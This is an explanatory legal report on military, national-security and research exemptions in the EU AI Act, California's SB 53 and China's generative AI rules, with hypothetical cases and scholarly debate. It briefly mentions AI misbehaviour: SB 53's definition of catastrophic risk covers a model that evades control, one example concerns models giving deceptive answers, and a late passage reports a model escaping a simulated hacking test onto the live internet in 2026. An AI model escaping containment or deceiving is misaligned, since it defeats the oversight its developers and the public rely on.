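# Military, national-security and research exemptions in frontier AI rules

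## What frontier AI rules require and how an exemption works

Frontier AI rules are laws for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants. Lawmakers fear that these models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that a developer could lose control of its own model. The European Union, China and the US state of California all have rules in force that apply to these models, but none covers everything. Some military AI, some scientific research and much of the work that companies do before a release fall outside them. An exemption is a provision that takes an actor, a purpose or an activity out of a rule, wholly or in part. How much it helps a developer depends on the duties it removes.

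### What the three regimes demand

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is a product or tool built around one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts CVs. The duties for systems depend mostly on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as high-risk and social scoring as one of nine banned practices. The duties for models depend on how general and capable they are. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it has to meet both sets of rules.

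The model rules have two tiers. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many distinct tasks and go into many products. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A provider (the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The upper tier begins at 10^25 operations, a hundred times more. Under *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model above that threshold is presumed to have capabilities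 on a par with the most advanced models and so to carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from such models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an upper-tier model must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

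California's law is narrower and mainly requires disclosure. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent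 danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. California does not require developers to commission audits, though two laws of September 2026 regulate who may audit AI, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage from training onwards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but these were recommendations and not law.

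China's rules have no computing threshold. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, govern services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. A small company with a popular chatbot may therefore have many obligations in China and none under SB 53. A provider must keep out content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to subvert the state, and take steps against discrimination. It must also use training data from lawful sources, protect users' personal information, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment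 and an algorithm filing. Regulators can warn a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### What sets the duties off

EU rules apply to a model upon its "placing on the market". *Article 3* of the AI Act defines this as the first supply of the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The model doesn't have to be launched publicly. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providing access through a programming interface, uploading the model to a public repository, and installing a copy on a single customer's own computers all count.

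Systems have a second trigger, "putting into service", which means supplying a system for first use in the EU, by a customer or by the provider itself. A model cannot be put into service on its own. But under the European Union's *Recital 97*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, a developer that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. The recital exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. Under its next sentence, however, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. It is unclear how far this applies to a model used only inside the company, since the same recital ties the model duties to placing on the market.

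California's requirements take effect at two points. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a sufficiently large training run, and if its revenue is also above the threshold, its framework must cover the model from then on. That framework must address internal use and the security of unreleased weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model). The transparency report is required later, when the company "deploys" the model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as focused on deployment-stage obligations, unlike SB 1047, a vetoed predecessor that would have required safety protocols before training began. That description is right about the transparency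 report, but the framework's obligations also apply before deployment.

China's rules have the simplest trigger of the three. They apply when someone offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, even if only through a programming interface.

Duties triggered by a release can also cover earlier work, so a company cannot make up for careless training on the day of release. Once a company offers a public service in China, it must answer for how it gathered and labelled its training data. In the EU, a provider that intends to sell a model has work to do beforehand. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says providers should evaluate a model, in particular before first placing it on the market, and the guidelines ask for notification before training ends if the provider can foresee that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The trigger mainly determines whether a developer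 has these duties.

### Five ways to leave work out

A rule can exempt work based on its purpose. *Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on what the system is for, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. If an army lends its system to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and the police have to ensure that the system complies.

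Another method is to exempt an activity. The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The exemption depends mainly on that purpose, not on the type of organisation, so it is not limited to universities and does not cover everything a university does. A research institute that buys an ordinary AI product to help with its experiments gets no exemption for that product.

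Exemption by trigger is broader because it requires no special purpose. Work is exempt until the event that triggers the duties occurs. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, and China's Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Even an openly commercial project qualifies until it is released. The European exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Chinese one ends as soon as the public can use the service.

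A rule may also not apply where it conflicts with another obligation. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. This kind of exemption requires comparing the statute and the contract duty by duty. A developer with a federal contract must still meet any duty in the statute that it can meet while performing the contract.

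The least visible method is exemption by definition, where the law applies to the developer but its definitions leave out a particular model or harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, whatever their size. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has similar gaps. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft by itself does not meet the definition, so the developer does not have to report it. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used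 for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Developers do not have to apply for an exemption under any of these provisions. Each developer decides whether it qualifies, and a regulator or court may later disagree. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines help developers decide but are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

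### One model in four situations

A hypothetical case shows how the exemptions combine. A San Francisco company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a language model called Heron using 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the European and Californian thresholds. The company plans to sell Heron in Europe eventually, and it does four things before then.

| What the company does | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Interim Measures |
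|---|---|---|---|
| Trains Heron and tests it in-house | Development and testing exempt, though the Commission expects early notification | Framework applies; summaries of internal-use risk go to the state | Exempt: no service to the public |
| Supplies a system built on Heron to a European army, for military use only | System exempt by purpose; the exclusion names systems and does not mention models | Transparency report due | Exempt |
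| Supplies a modified Heron to a US federal agency, under a contract that forbids publishing anything about that version | No trigger: nothing supplied or used in the EU | Public report gives way if the conflict is strict; other duties remain | Exempt |
| Opens a chatbot to the public in France and China | All model duties, including those for systemic risk, plus any that apply to the chatbot as a system | Framework applies; transparency report due for a new or substantially modified model | Provider duties apply, with assessment and filing if the service can sway public opinion |

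The army sale is the clearest case of a project that is exempt from one law but bound by another. The EU's AI Act does not apply to the system because its purpose is military. California's SB 53 still requires the company to publish a report on the model, because the army counts as a third party like any other customer. SB 53 has no general military exemption, and its allowances for the US federal government do not extend to foreign governments.

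The federal contract forbids publication, so it conflicts with the duty to publish a transparency report about the modified version. It does not obviously conflict with the duty to report a critical safety incident, because that report goes to a state office in confidence. A contract that barred the company from disclosing anything to outsiders would be harder to reconcile with that duty.

### Exemption and secrecy

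Some apparent exemptions only keep information from the public. SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must still write the document and keep the full version for five years. It must also describe, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, what kind of material it removed and why. Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request, but the developer must still send them to the state.

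Partial exemptions, such as the EU's for open-source models, remove some duties and leave others. A provider that releases a model free of charge under an open licence, and makes its weights public, need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for businesses that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

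Redaction and full exemption differ in who can check a developer's work. A developer that redacts its framework shows the public less, but it must still follow the whole framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. A fully exempt developer may have no framework to follow and no official to report to. Under China's Interim Measures, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and the inspectors must keep confidential any state or commercial secrets they learn. The Measures do not require this explanation from a company that only does research and never serves the public.

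## The EU excludes military and national-security AI, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, exempted only military systems. Over the next three years, national governments widened the exemption to cover defence and national security, despite resistance in the European Parliament.

### How national security entered the text

The Commission proposed that the Act should not apply to systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". In late 2021 Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Its compromise text changed the last words to "military or national security purposes". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a critique from the time of the negotiations, prints the two versions side by side. The change narrowed the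 Act's scope, because the Commission's wording, taken at face value, would have covered software that an intelligence agency uses to watch people in its own country, though Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency’s work* called it a clarification.

France became the exemption's firmest defender. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) reported in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, using leaked minutes of meetings between the member states' ambassadors, that the French representative said on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting. The exclusion had been in the Council's text for a year by then, so the minutes don't show who first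 asked for it. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to "the will of a number of Member States". All the governments accepted them when the Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The national-security exemption remained a demand of the governments. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note that the Spanish presidency wrote in October, describes the exemption as the Council's and offers two compromises. Under the first, the Act would simply have left member states their responsibilities for defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The second would have kept the defence exclusion, used more flexible wording for national security,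 and possibly cited the relevant case law in the recitals. Either would have given a court more room to apply the Act to private companies that supply security agencies. The final text does not include the phrase "in line with EU law" or the case-law citation.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. They settled the rules for general-purpose models first, and Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed there, according to Agence Europe. They negotiated security on the last day, when the Council had the advantage. A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

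The exclusion proposed during those final talks was still narrower than the one in the final article. Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List* published the Council's text from the talks, in which the exclusion of AI systems covers only "military or defence purposes". National security appears only in an opening sentence that protects the member states' competences. The Council's summary of the deal, reproduced in Key4biz's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), makes the same distinction. The final article adds national security to the excluded purposes. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, the ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024 with few last-minute changes. None of these accounts identifies who asked for the national-security change.

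The addition matters most to private companies. The opening sentence covers any body that a member state has entrusted with a national-security task. A firm that builds a surveillance tool on its own initiative and then looks for an intelligence agency to buy it has not been entrusted with such a task, so it needs the longer list to be exempt.

### What Article 2(3) says

The final article, reproduced with its recitals in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, has three parts. First, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' competences in national security. Second, it does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used only for the excluded purposes. Third, it does not apply to certain systems that stay outside the EU but whose output is used there.

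The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. If a company sells the same navigation program to an army for its drones and to a farm-machinery maker for its tractors, it cannot rely on the exclusion for that program. A system that serves both an army and an intelligence service can still be excluded, because the exclusion lists both purposes. Recital 24 opens without the word "exclusively", but a recital can only explain an article, not widen it, and the rest of the recital deals at length with systems that have mixed purposes.

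The phrase "where and in so far" limits the exclusion to a particular sale or use, so the same program can be outside the Act when an army uses it and inside it when the police do. The 2021 draft based the exclusion on what a system was "developed or used" for, whereas the final text bases it on the purpose for which the system is marketed, put into service or used. An army can therefore rely on the exclusion for a system with civilian origins, but a later civilian user cannot claim it just because the system was originally military.

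The exclusion also covers products that an army uses "with or without modification". An army can plan operations with an ordinary office assistant, or pay a contractor to retrain it on classified data, and the Act applies to neither use. Without this phrase, a regulator could have argued that an unmodified civilian product remains civilian when soldiers use it. Modification alone does not exempt a product, however. If a bank also receives the retrained version, that version no longer has an exclusively military purpose.

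The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it includes private contractors. This wording also settles a question that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law raised about whether the early drafts covered a company that develops a military system without a government order. Under the final text, such a company can rely on the exclusion when it markets the system exclusively for military use. The wording also means that a defence ministry that uses AI to sort applications for civilian office jobs is not exempt merely because it is a defence ministry, although it could argue that staffing serves defence.

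The Act normally applies to companies abroad when people in the EU use their systems' output, even if the systems themselves never enter the EU market. The clause on output exempts these companies if the output serves only excluded purposes in the EU. For example, a contractor in Virginia might run satellite images through its own system and send a list of enemy positions to the Polish army. The contractor is exempt if the list has only military uses, but the exemption no longer applies if Polish police also use it to find smugglers. The final clause adds national security, but it is stricter on mixed use than the Council's December draft, which lacked the word "exclusively".

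### Where national security ends

The Act does not define "military", "defence" or "national security" purposes. The first two are unclear mainly in borderline cases. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether an army that uses facial recognition to identify people on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission has a military purpose, and what happens if civilian staff run the same system on the same mission. The final text adds "defence" to the Commission's "military", which helps with the first case more than the second.

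"National security" is harder to define because it overlaps with police work. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on telecommunications data, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defined it as preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its people, such as terrorism. But the Act's definition of law enforcement, reproduced alongside the recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, includes preventing threats to public security, so a bomb plot fits both definitions.

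In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the legal scholar Vogiatzoglou (2024) uses the Court's case law to distinguish threats to national security, which are severe and either present or foreseeable, from threats to public security, which are general and permanent. She doubts that anyone can apply this distinction when a product goes on sale, because a supplier cannot know in advance which kind of threat its customer will face.

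The exemption's boundary is blurred, but many uses still fall outside it. A police force that films a march to identify people who block a road is enforcing the law, so the Act applies unless the police can show that national security was their only purpose. Maggiore and colleagues therefore overstate the exemption when they write that police with national-security concerns could now freely direct AI surveillance at climate demonstrations.

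The risk is that a government claims the national-security exemption and nobody tests the claim. In 2025 Hungary criminalised taking part in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that Hungary had not invoked the exemption but could easily do so. Civil-society groups asked the Commission to challenge Hungary under the Act's ban on certain uses of live facial recognition.

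### Systems with two purposes, or a new one

Recital 24 covers three cases in which a system has both excluded and civilian uses. If a company markets a system for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one, it must make the system comply with the Act, though the army's own use stays exempt. If an army uses a system sold for civilian use, the military use is exempt and the company's duties towards its civilian customers do not change. If a military system moves to civilian or police use, the new user must make it comply, unless it already does.

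The last rule puts the burden of compliance on the party that knows least about the system. A police force that borrows an army's surveillance system did not build it and may not have clearance to see the data behind it. Constantino and van der Linden (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* that the system will probably count as high-risk when police use it, so it would need to meet every requirement for such systems and carry the EU's CE mark. They ask what guarantees that anyone will meet these requirements, and they find no answer in the recital.

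*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) includes interviews with several people who share the worry. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX said that military developers may train systems on classified or biased data, or on data that people never agreed to share, and that these systems may later fail EU standards. Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, argued that by the time a system reaches civilian users, regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or what assumptions went into the design.

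This objection is strong for a tool that a contractor built in secret for one army. It is weaker for a military product built on a commercial model, because the model's developer will already have documented it under the Act. But that documentation does not cover what the contractor added, which may be what makes the product dangerous when police use it.

### Does the exclusion cover models?

The military and national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) and the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". The difference could matter a great deal to a frontier developer, because the systemic-risk duties apply to models. It is not obvious that a company is exempt from those duties if it trains a general-purpose model and sells it only to a European defence ministry.

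Read literally, the military exclusion does not cover models, since it mentions only systems and the Commission counts even a copy installed for one customer as placing the model on the market. The drafting history supports this reading. In the Slovenian text of 2021, the research clauses also mentioned only systems. Lawmakers later added models to the research clauses but not to the military clause, although they were still editing the military clause after December 2023. A court could infer that the difference was deliberate.

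A court could also conclude that legislators left models out of the military exclusion by mistake. The exclusion predates the rules for models, and its wording may not have been updated to cover them. It would be odd to exempt an army's targeting system but require its supplier to publish a summary of the data used to train it.

The supplier's best argument for exemption rests on the opening sentence of Article 2(3), which does not mention systems. It says the Act "shall not, in any event" affect member states' competences in national security, whatever body they entrust with the task. If a ministry commissions a model for that purpose, a duty to report the model's failures to the Commission could expose what the ministry is doing, and so arguably interferes with that competence. The supplier would have to make this argument separately for each duty, and it is much harder to see how a copyright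 policy would endanger national security.

The company could also sell the ministry a finished system with the model inside. Article 2(3) plainly excludes that system, but under Recital 97, selling it also places the model on the market. The company would have to argue that a sale outside the Act cannot trigger a duty under it. That argument is reasonable, but the text neither confirms it nor rules it out.

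The legal uncertainty is limited to general-purpose models that a company supplies only to defence customers. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it has placed nothing on the market, because it has made no commercial supply, and a model that can only recognise ships on radar is not general-purpose. A company that supplies general-purpose models only to defence customers would be unwise to assume that it is exempt, and its position is strongest if it sells a complete system under a government commission.

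### One model, three buyers

The company that trained Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, now sells products built on it to the public, a police force and an army, all in the EU. The police product judges the reliability of evidence, a use already on the negotiators' draft high-risk list in the text Henning published. The army product plans supply routes near the front.

| What happens | Do the rules for systems apply? | Who must ensure compliance |
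|---|---|---|
| The company opens a chatbot to the public | Yes, any that apply to chatbots | The company |
| The company sells the evidence tool to the police | Yes, those for high-risk systems once they take effect | The company, with separate duties for the police as user |
| The company sells the route planner to the army alone | No | Nobody |
| The company sells one data-analysis tool to both the police and the army | Yes, except for the army's own use | The company, with separate duties for the police as user |
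| The army lends its route planner to the police for a weekend | Yes, for the police use | The police |

The model duties apply in every row because Heron is on the public market. They are harder to apply if Heron fails inside the army's route planner and soldiers die. The Act covers Heron and requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but it excludes the army's use, and the army may refuse to hand over the details. Article 2(3) does not specify whether the reporting duty or the military exclusion prevails.

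A supplier with both kinds of customer can develop two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not, or sell the same compliant product to everyone, as in the table's fourth row. Vogiatzoglou concludes that such a supplier will have to develop at least two systems, but selling one product may cost less than maintaining a second version. She herself doubts that AI built solely for national security would be profitable. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build such systems alone, so what they can use depends heavily on what their commercial suppliers choose to make.

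### The Treaty against the Court

The legal case for the exclusion rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 cites this article to justify excluding both military and defence uses and national-security uses. It gives a further reason for the military exclusion, which is that public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

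*La Quadrature du Net* weakens that argument. The case concerned national rules requiring telecommunications companies to store and process customers' data for security reasons. The Court held that a national-security aim does not by itself exempt a member state from EU law. Vogiatzoglou reads the ruling as confining the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. Once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review the state's actions.

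Article 2(3) takes the opposite approach by explicitly exempting private companies. Vogiatzoglou describes this as a deliberate response. Member states tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications, and then got it into the AI Act. She argues that the Court's case law ranks as primary law, above the Act, so the exclusion arguably conflicts with it. A future ruling could bring the Act back into line with that case law.

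Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the same judgment that the Treaty did not require the EU to exempt national-security AI, which is easier to defend. *La Quadrature du Net* stops a member state from using Article 4(2) to escape an EU law that already covers an activity, but it does not obviously oblige the EU to write such a law. Lawmakers may regulate less than the Treaty allows, and in Article 2(3) they did so expressly.

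The stronger reading has some support, though. The EU's data-protection laws also exclude national security, and according to Vogiatzoglou, the Court's case law limits that exclusion to purely governmental work. The Court could treat the AI Act the same way, but it would have to read the words "regardless of the type of entity" very narrowly or find them incompatible with higher law.

Under the ruling, EU data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already apply when an intelligence service runs an AI system on records that internet providers first collected. The supplier may have no obligations under the AI Act but still be responsible for the personal data in the system. Only systems that use no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU, fall entirely outside data-protection law.

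### Objections and replies

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wrote its critique with the support of EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups. It mainly objected that nobody can identify in advance a technology that will serve only national security. Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, was nominally such a product, but governments allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement. The center argued that developers will not build separate tools for investigating a drug gang and a bomb threat. It also feared that states could cite national security to revive banned practices, such as live facial recognition in public places.

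The group accepted a military exclusion but wanted it limited to operations by military forces under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It opposed a blanket exemption for national-security AI and proposed that each exception be strictly necessary and proportionate. The paper added that exempting these systems could give security services worse tools where errors do the most harm, since the Act mostly requires systems to be accurate, robust and secure.

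Defenders of the exclusion first argue that security is a national competence. Recital 24 refers to the specific national rules that already govern security work, and in some countries those rules are demanding. Constantino and van der Linden cite the Dutch intelligence service's 2017 statute, which requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms. They consider these requirements similar to the Act's own, so a second set might add little. But this argument depends on the quality of national law, and they doubt that it holds for states with questionable records in intelligence work. They would have preferred common rules for all member states.

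Secrecy is a separate argument for the exclusion. Recital 24 mentions the "operational needs" of national-security work, and an agency that had to list its surveillance tools in a public database would tell its targets what to avoid. But the Act has other ways to protect secrets. During the negotiations, the Spanish presidency suggested letting police and border authorities register their systems in a closed part of the EU database, and the draft text let the police withhold sensitive operational data from suppliers. These measures hide information but leave the other duties in place, so secrecy seems to justify confidential supervision of security agencies more readily than no supervision under the Act.

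Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Armies have good reason to enforce these standards, since a faulty system can kill their own soldiers. Slijper replied that military AI keeps changing after purchase and would need continuous monitoring to meet civilian requirements. Procurement standards also protect the buyer first, and people whom a military system wrongly identifies as threats are not party to the contract.

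Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the AI Act's exemption would have little effect in practice, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that such protections mostly take effect after a violation, and that the people affected often cannot bring a complaint. Ekker is right that an exempt practice can still be illegal under other laws, but the Act was meant to add checks before a system causes harm, and the exemption removes those.

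### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its own AI convention in 2024. Under Article 3, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national-security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. A December 2023 draft exempted only "essential" security interests, as Constantino and van der Linden note, but the final text dropped that word. The convention does not apply to national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its security exemption is wider than Article 2(3) of the AI Act in one respect, because it lacks the word "exclusively", but it requires respect for international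 law and democratic institutions, which Article 2(3) does not. Vogiatzoglou finds even this conditional exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope. All EU member states are bound by that older convention and remain liable under it if their security services use AI to violate human rights.

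## The EU exempts scientific research and work before release, 2021 to 2025

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no exemption for research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) reports that the Commission had not reviewed how the Act would affect academic research, and that legal scholars criticised the gap. Slovenia's compromise text of late 2021 added research clauses, but they covered only AI systems. The final Act has two research exemptions, which also cover AI models, and a further exception in its definition of a general-purpose AI model.

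The Act exempts research because it should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research, according to Recital 25 as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the Act. A laboratory that builds an AI system and uses it in its own study has put that system into service, because the Act's definition includes a provider's own use. Without an exemption, a university that built exam-grading software to study its biases could therefore need much the same risk management, data governance and documentation as a company that sells such software to schools.

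### Systems built and used only for science

Article 2(6), the scientific research exemption, covers any system or model "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research. The exemption has no time limit, so a laboratory can run a finished system for years without the Act applying. But the developer must have built the system only for scientific research, and its users must use it only for that. The University of Girona's guidance for its researchers, *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, stresses that both conditions must hold at once.

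Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, apply the exemptions to medical examples. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory is exempt, but a hospital research unit that builds a diagnostic tool and then uses it in routine care is not. A university that buys a company's lung-cancer tool purely for study is not exempt either, because the company built the tool to diagnose patients. The exemptions are harder to apply to a team that starts building a melanoma detector for patients, then changes its mind and finishes it as a research instrument. Under a literal reading of the Act, the team's original aim rules out the exemption even though no doctor will ever use the system on a patient. Meszaros and colleagues find that result illogical but can't exclude it.

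The research exemption in Article 2(6) refers to "putting into service" but not "placing on the market". Wernick and Meding conclude that it doesn't protect a researcher who releases a system to the public, even free of charge. Meszaros and colleagues assume that a release solely for research also qualifies. The wording favours Wernick and Meding's narrower reading. The Act also defines "putting into service" only for systems, so a model on its own cannot literally meet the condition.

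Recital 109 seems to offer a broader exemption. It excuses people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which suggests that research use alone might qualify. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, doubts this because a recital cannot override an article.

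Wernick and Meding also warn that the research exemptions do not cover the practices the Act bans, so even in-house research on a banned system could lead to liability. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which exempts qualifying systems from the whole Act. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) point out in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* that the Act's separate exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, but Article 2(6) has no such limit. Under Recital 25, exempt research should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law. A hospital's exempt project, for example, must still comply with data-protection rules.

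### Work before release

Article 2(8), the pre-market exemption, covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. It does not require a scientific purpose, so a company can intend from the first day to sell the result. Pistillo argues that this is hardly an exception, because the Act's scope already depends on whether a system or model has gone on the market or into service. He adds that it is unclear whether the exemption covers everything from early experiments through pre-training (the long run in which a model learns from bulk data) to later fine-tuning, or only some of these steps.

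Article 2(6) exempts systems based on their purpose, while Article 2(8) exempts work done on a system before anyone uses it. A drug company that trains its own model to search for new compounds relies on Article 2(8) during training. Once its chemists start using the finished system, only Article 2(6) can provide a research exemption.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a hospital that tries out a diagnostic system for six months, which requires the patients' consent and the authorities' approval. Wernick and Meding add that the tester of a high-risk system needs a written testing plan, or can instead use a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator supervises the trial.

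It is harder to tell exempt research from real-world testing when nobody acts on the results. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a device in a hospital room that records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to a laboratory, where the developer checks its system's predictions without showing any output to doctors. They think this may still count as real-world testing if the system is meant for diagnosis, because the developer is testing it for that purpose outside the laboratory. If the device only checks whether the microphone and the data link work, the exemption probably still applies.

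Meszaros and colleagues also list ways a developer might try to avoid the testing rules. It could feed small amounts of live data into what it calls a simulation, or submit one harmless component for approval and keep the diagnostic models that depend on it "in the lab". A Belgian company could hire an Indian one to test its model on patients in India. They expect such schemes to fail, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the provider is. This reasoning is weaker for the third scheme, because the patients are in India and the Act would apply only if the results that the Belgian company receives count as output used in the EU.

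The testing rules suit a diagnostic tool, which has one intended purpose and an obvious place of use, but they suit a frontier model less well. If a developer tests a model's hacking skills in a simulated network and the model gets out onto the live internet, as happened in 2026, the article leaves unclear whether the test has become a real-world one.

### Models that the definition leaves out

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Whereas Article 2(8) exempts an activity, this exclusion means that an unreleased model in development is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so the duties on general-purpose AI models do not apply to it.

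Recital 97 describes the same exclusion more strictly. It covers models used before marketing for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, while the article does not use the word "sole". A company that tests an unreleased model and also has it write code for a live product meets the article's test, at least for the testing, but fails the recital's. Wernick and Meding ask how prototyping, which is a step towards a product, can be a sole purpose if the Act treats sole purposes as strictly here as in Article 2(6).

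### What "scientific" means

The Act does not define scientific research, and Meszaros and colleagues report that EU law has no harmonised definition. Recital 25 gives the main clue to the term's meaning, because it treats "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until release. A frontier developer's research can easily be both scientific and product-oriented. For example, a method for finding out why a model produces deceptive answers is a scientific result, and it may also make the developer's next chatbot easier to sell.

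Pistillo looks for an answer in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process orientated research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. It may take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, one based on the scale of the work and the other on its purpose.

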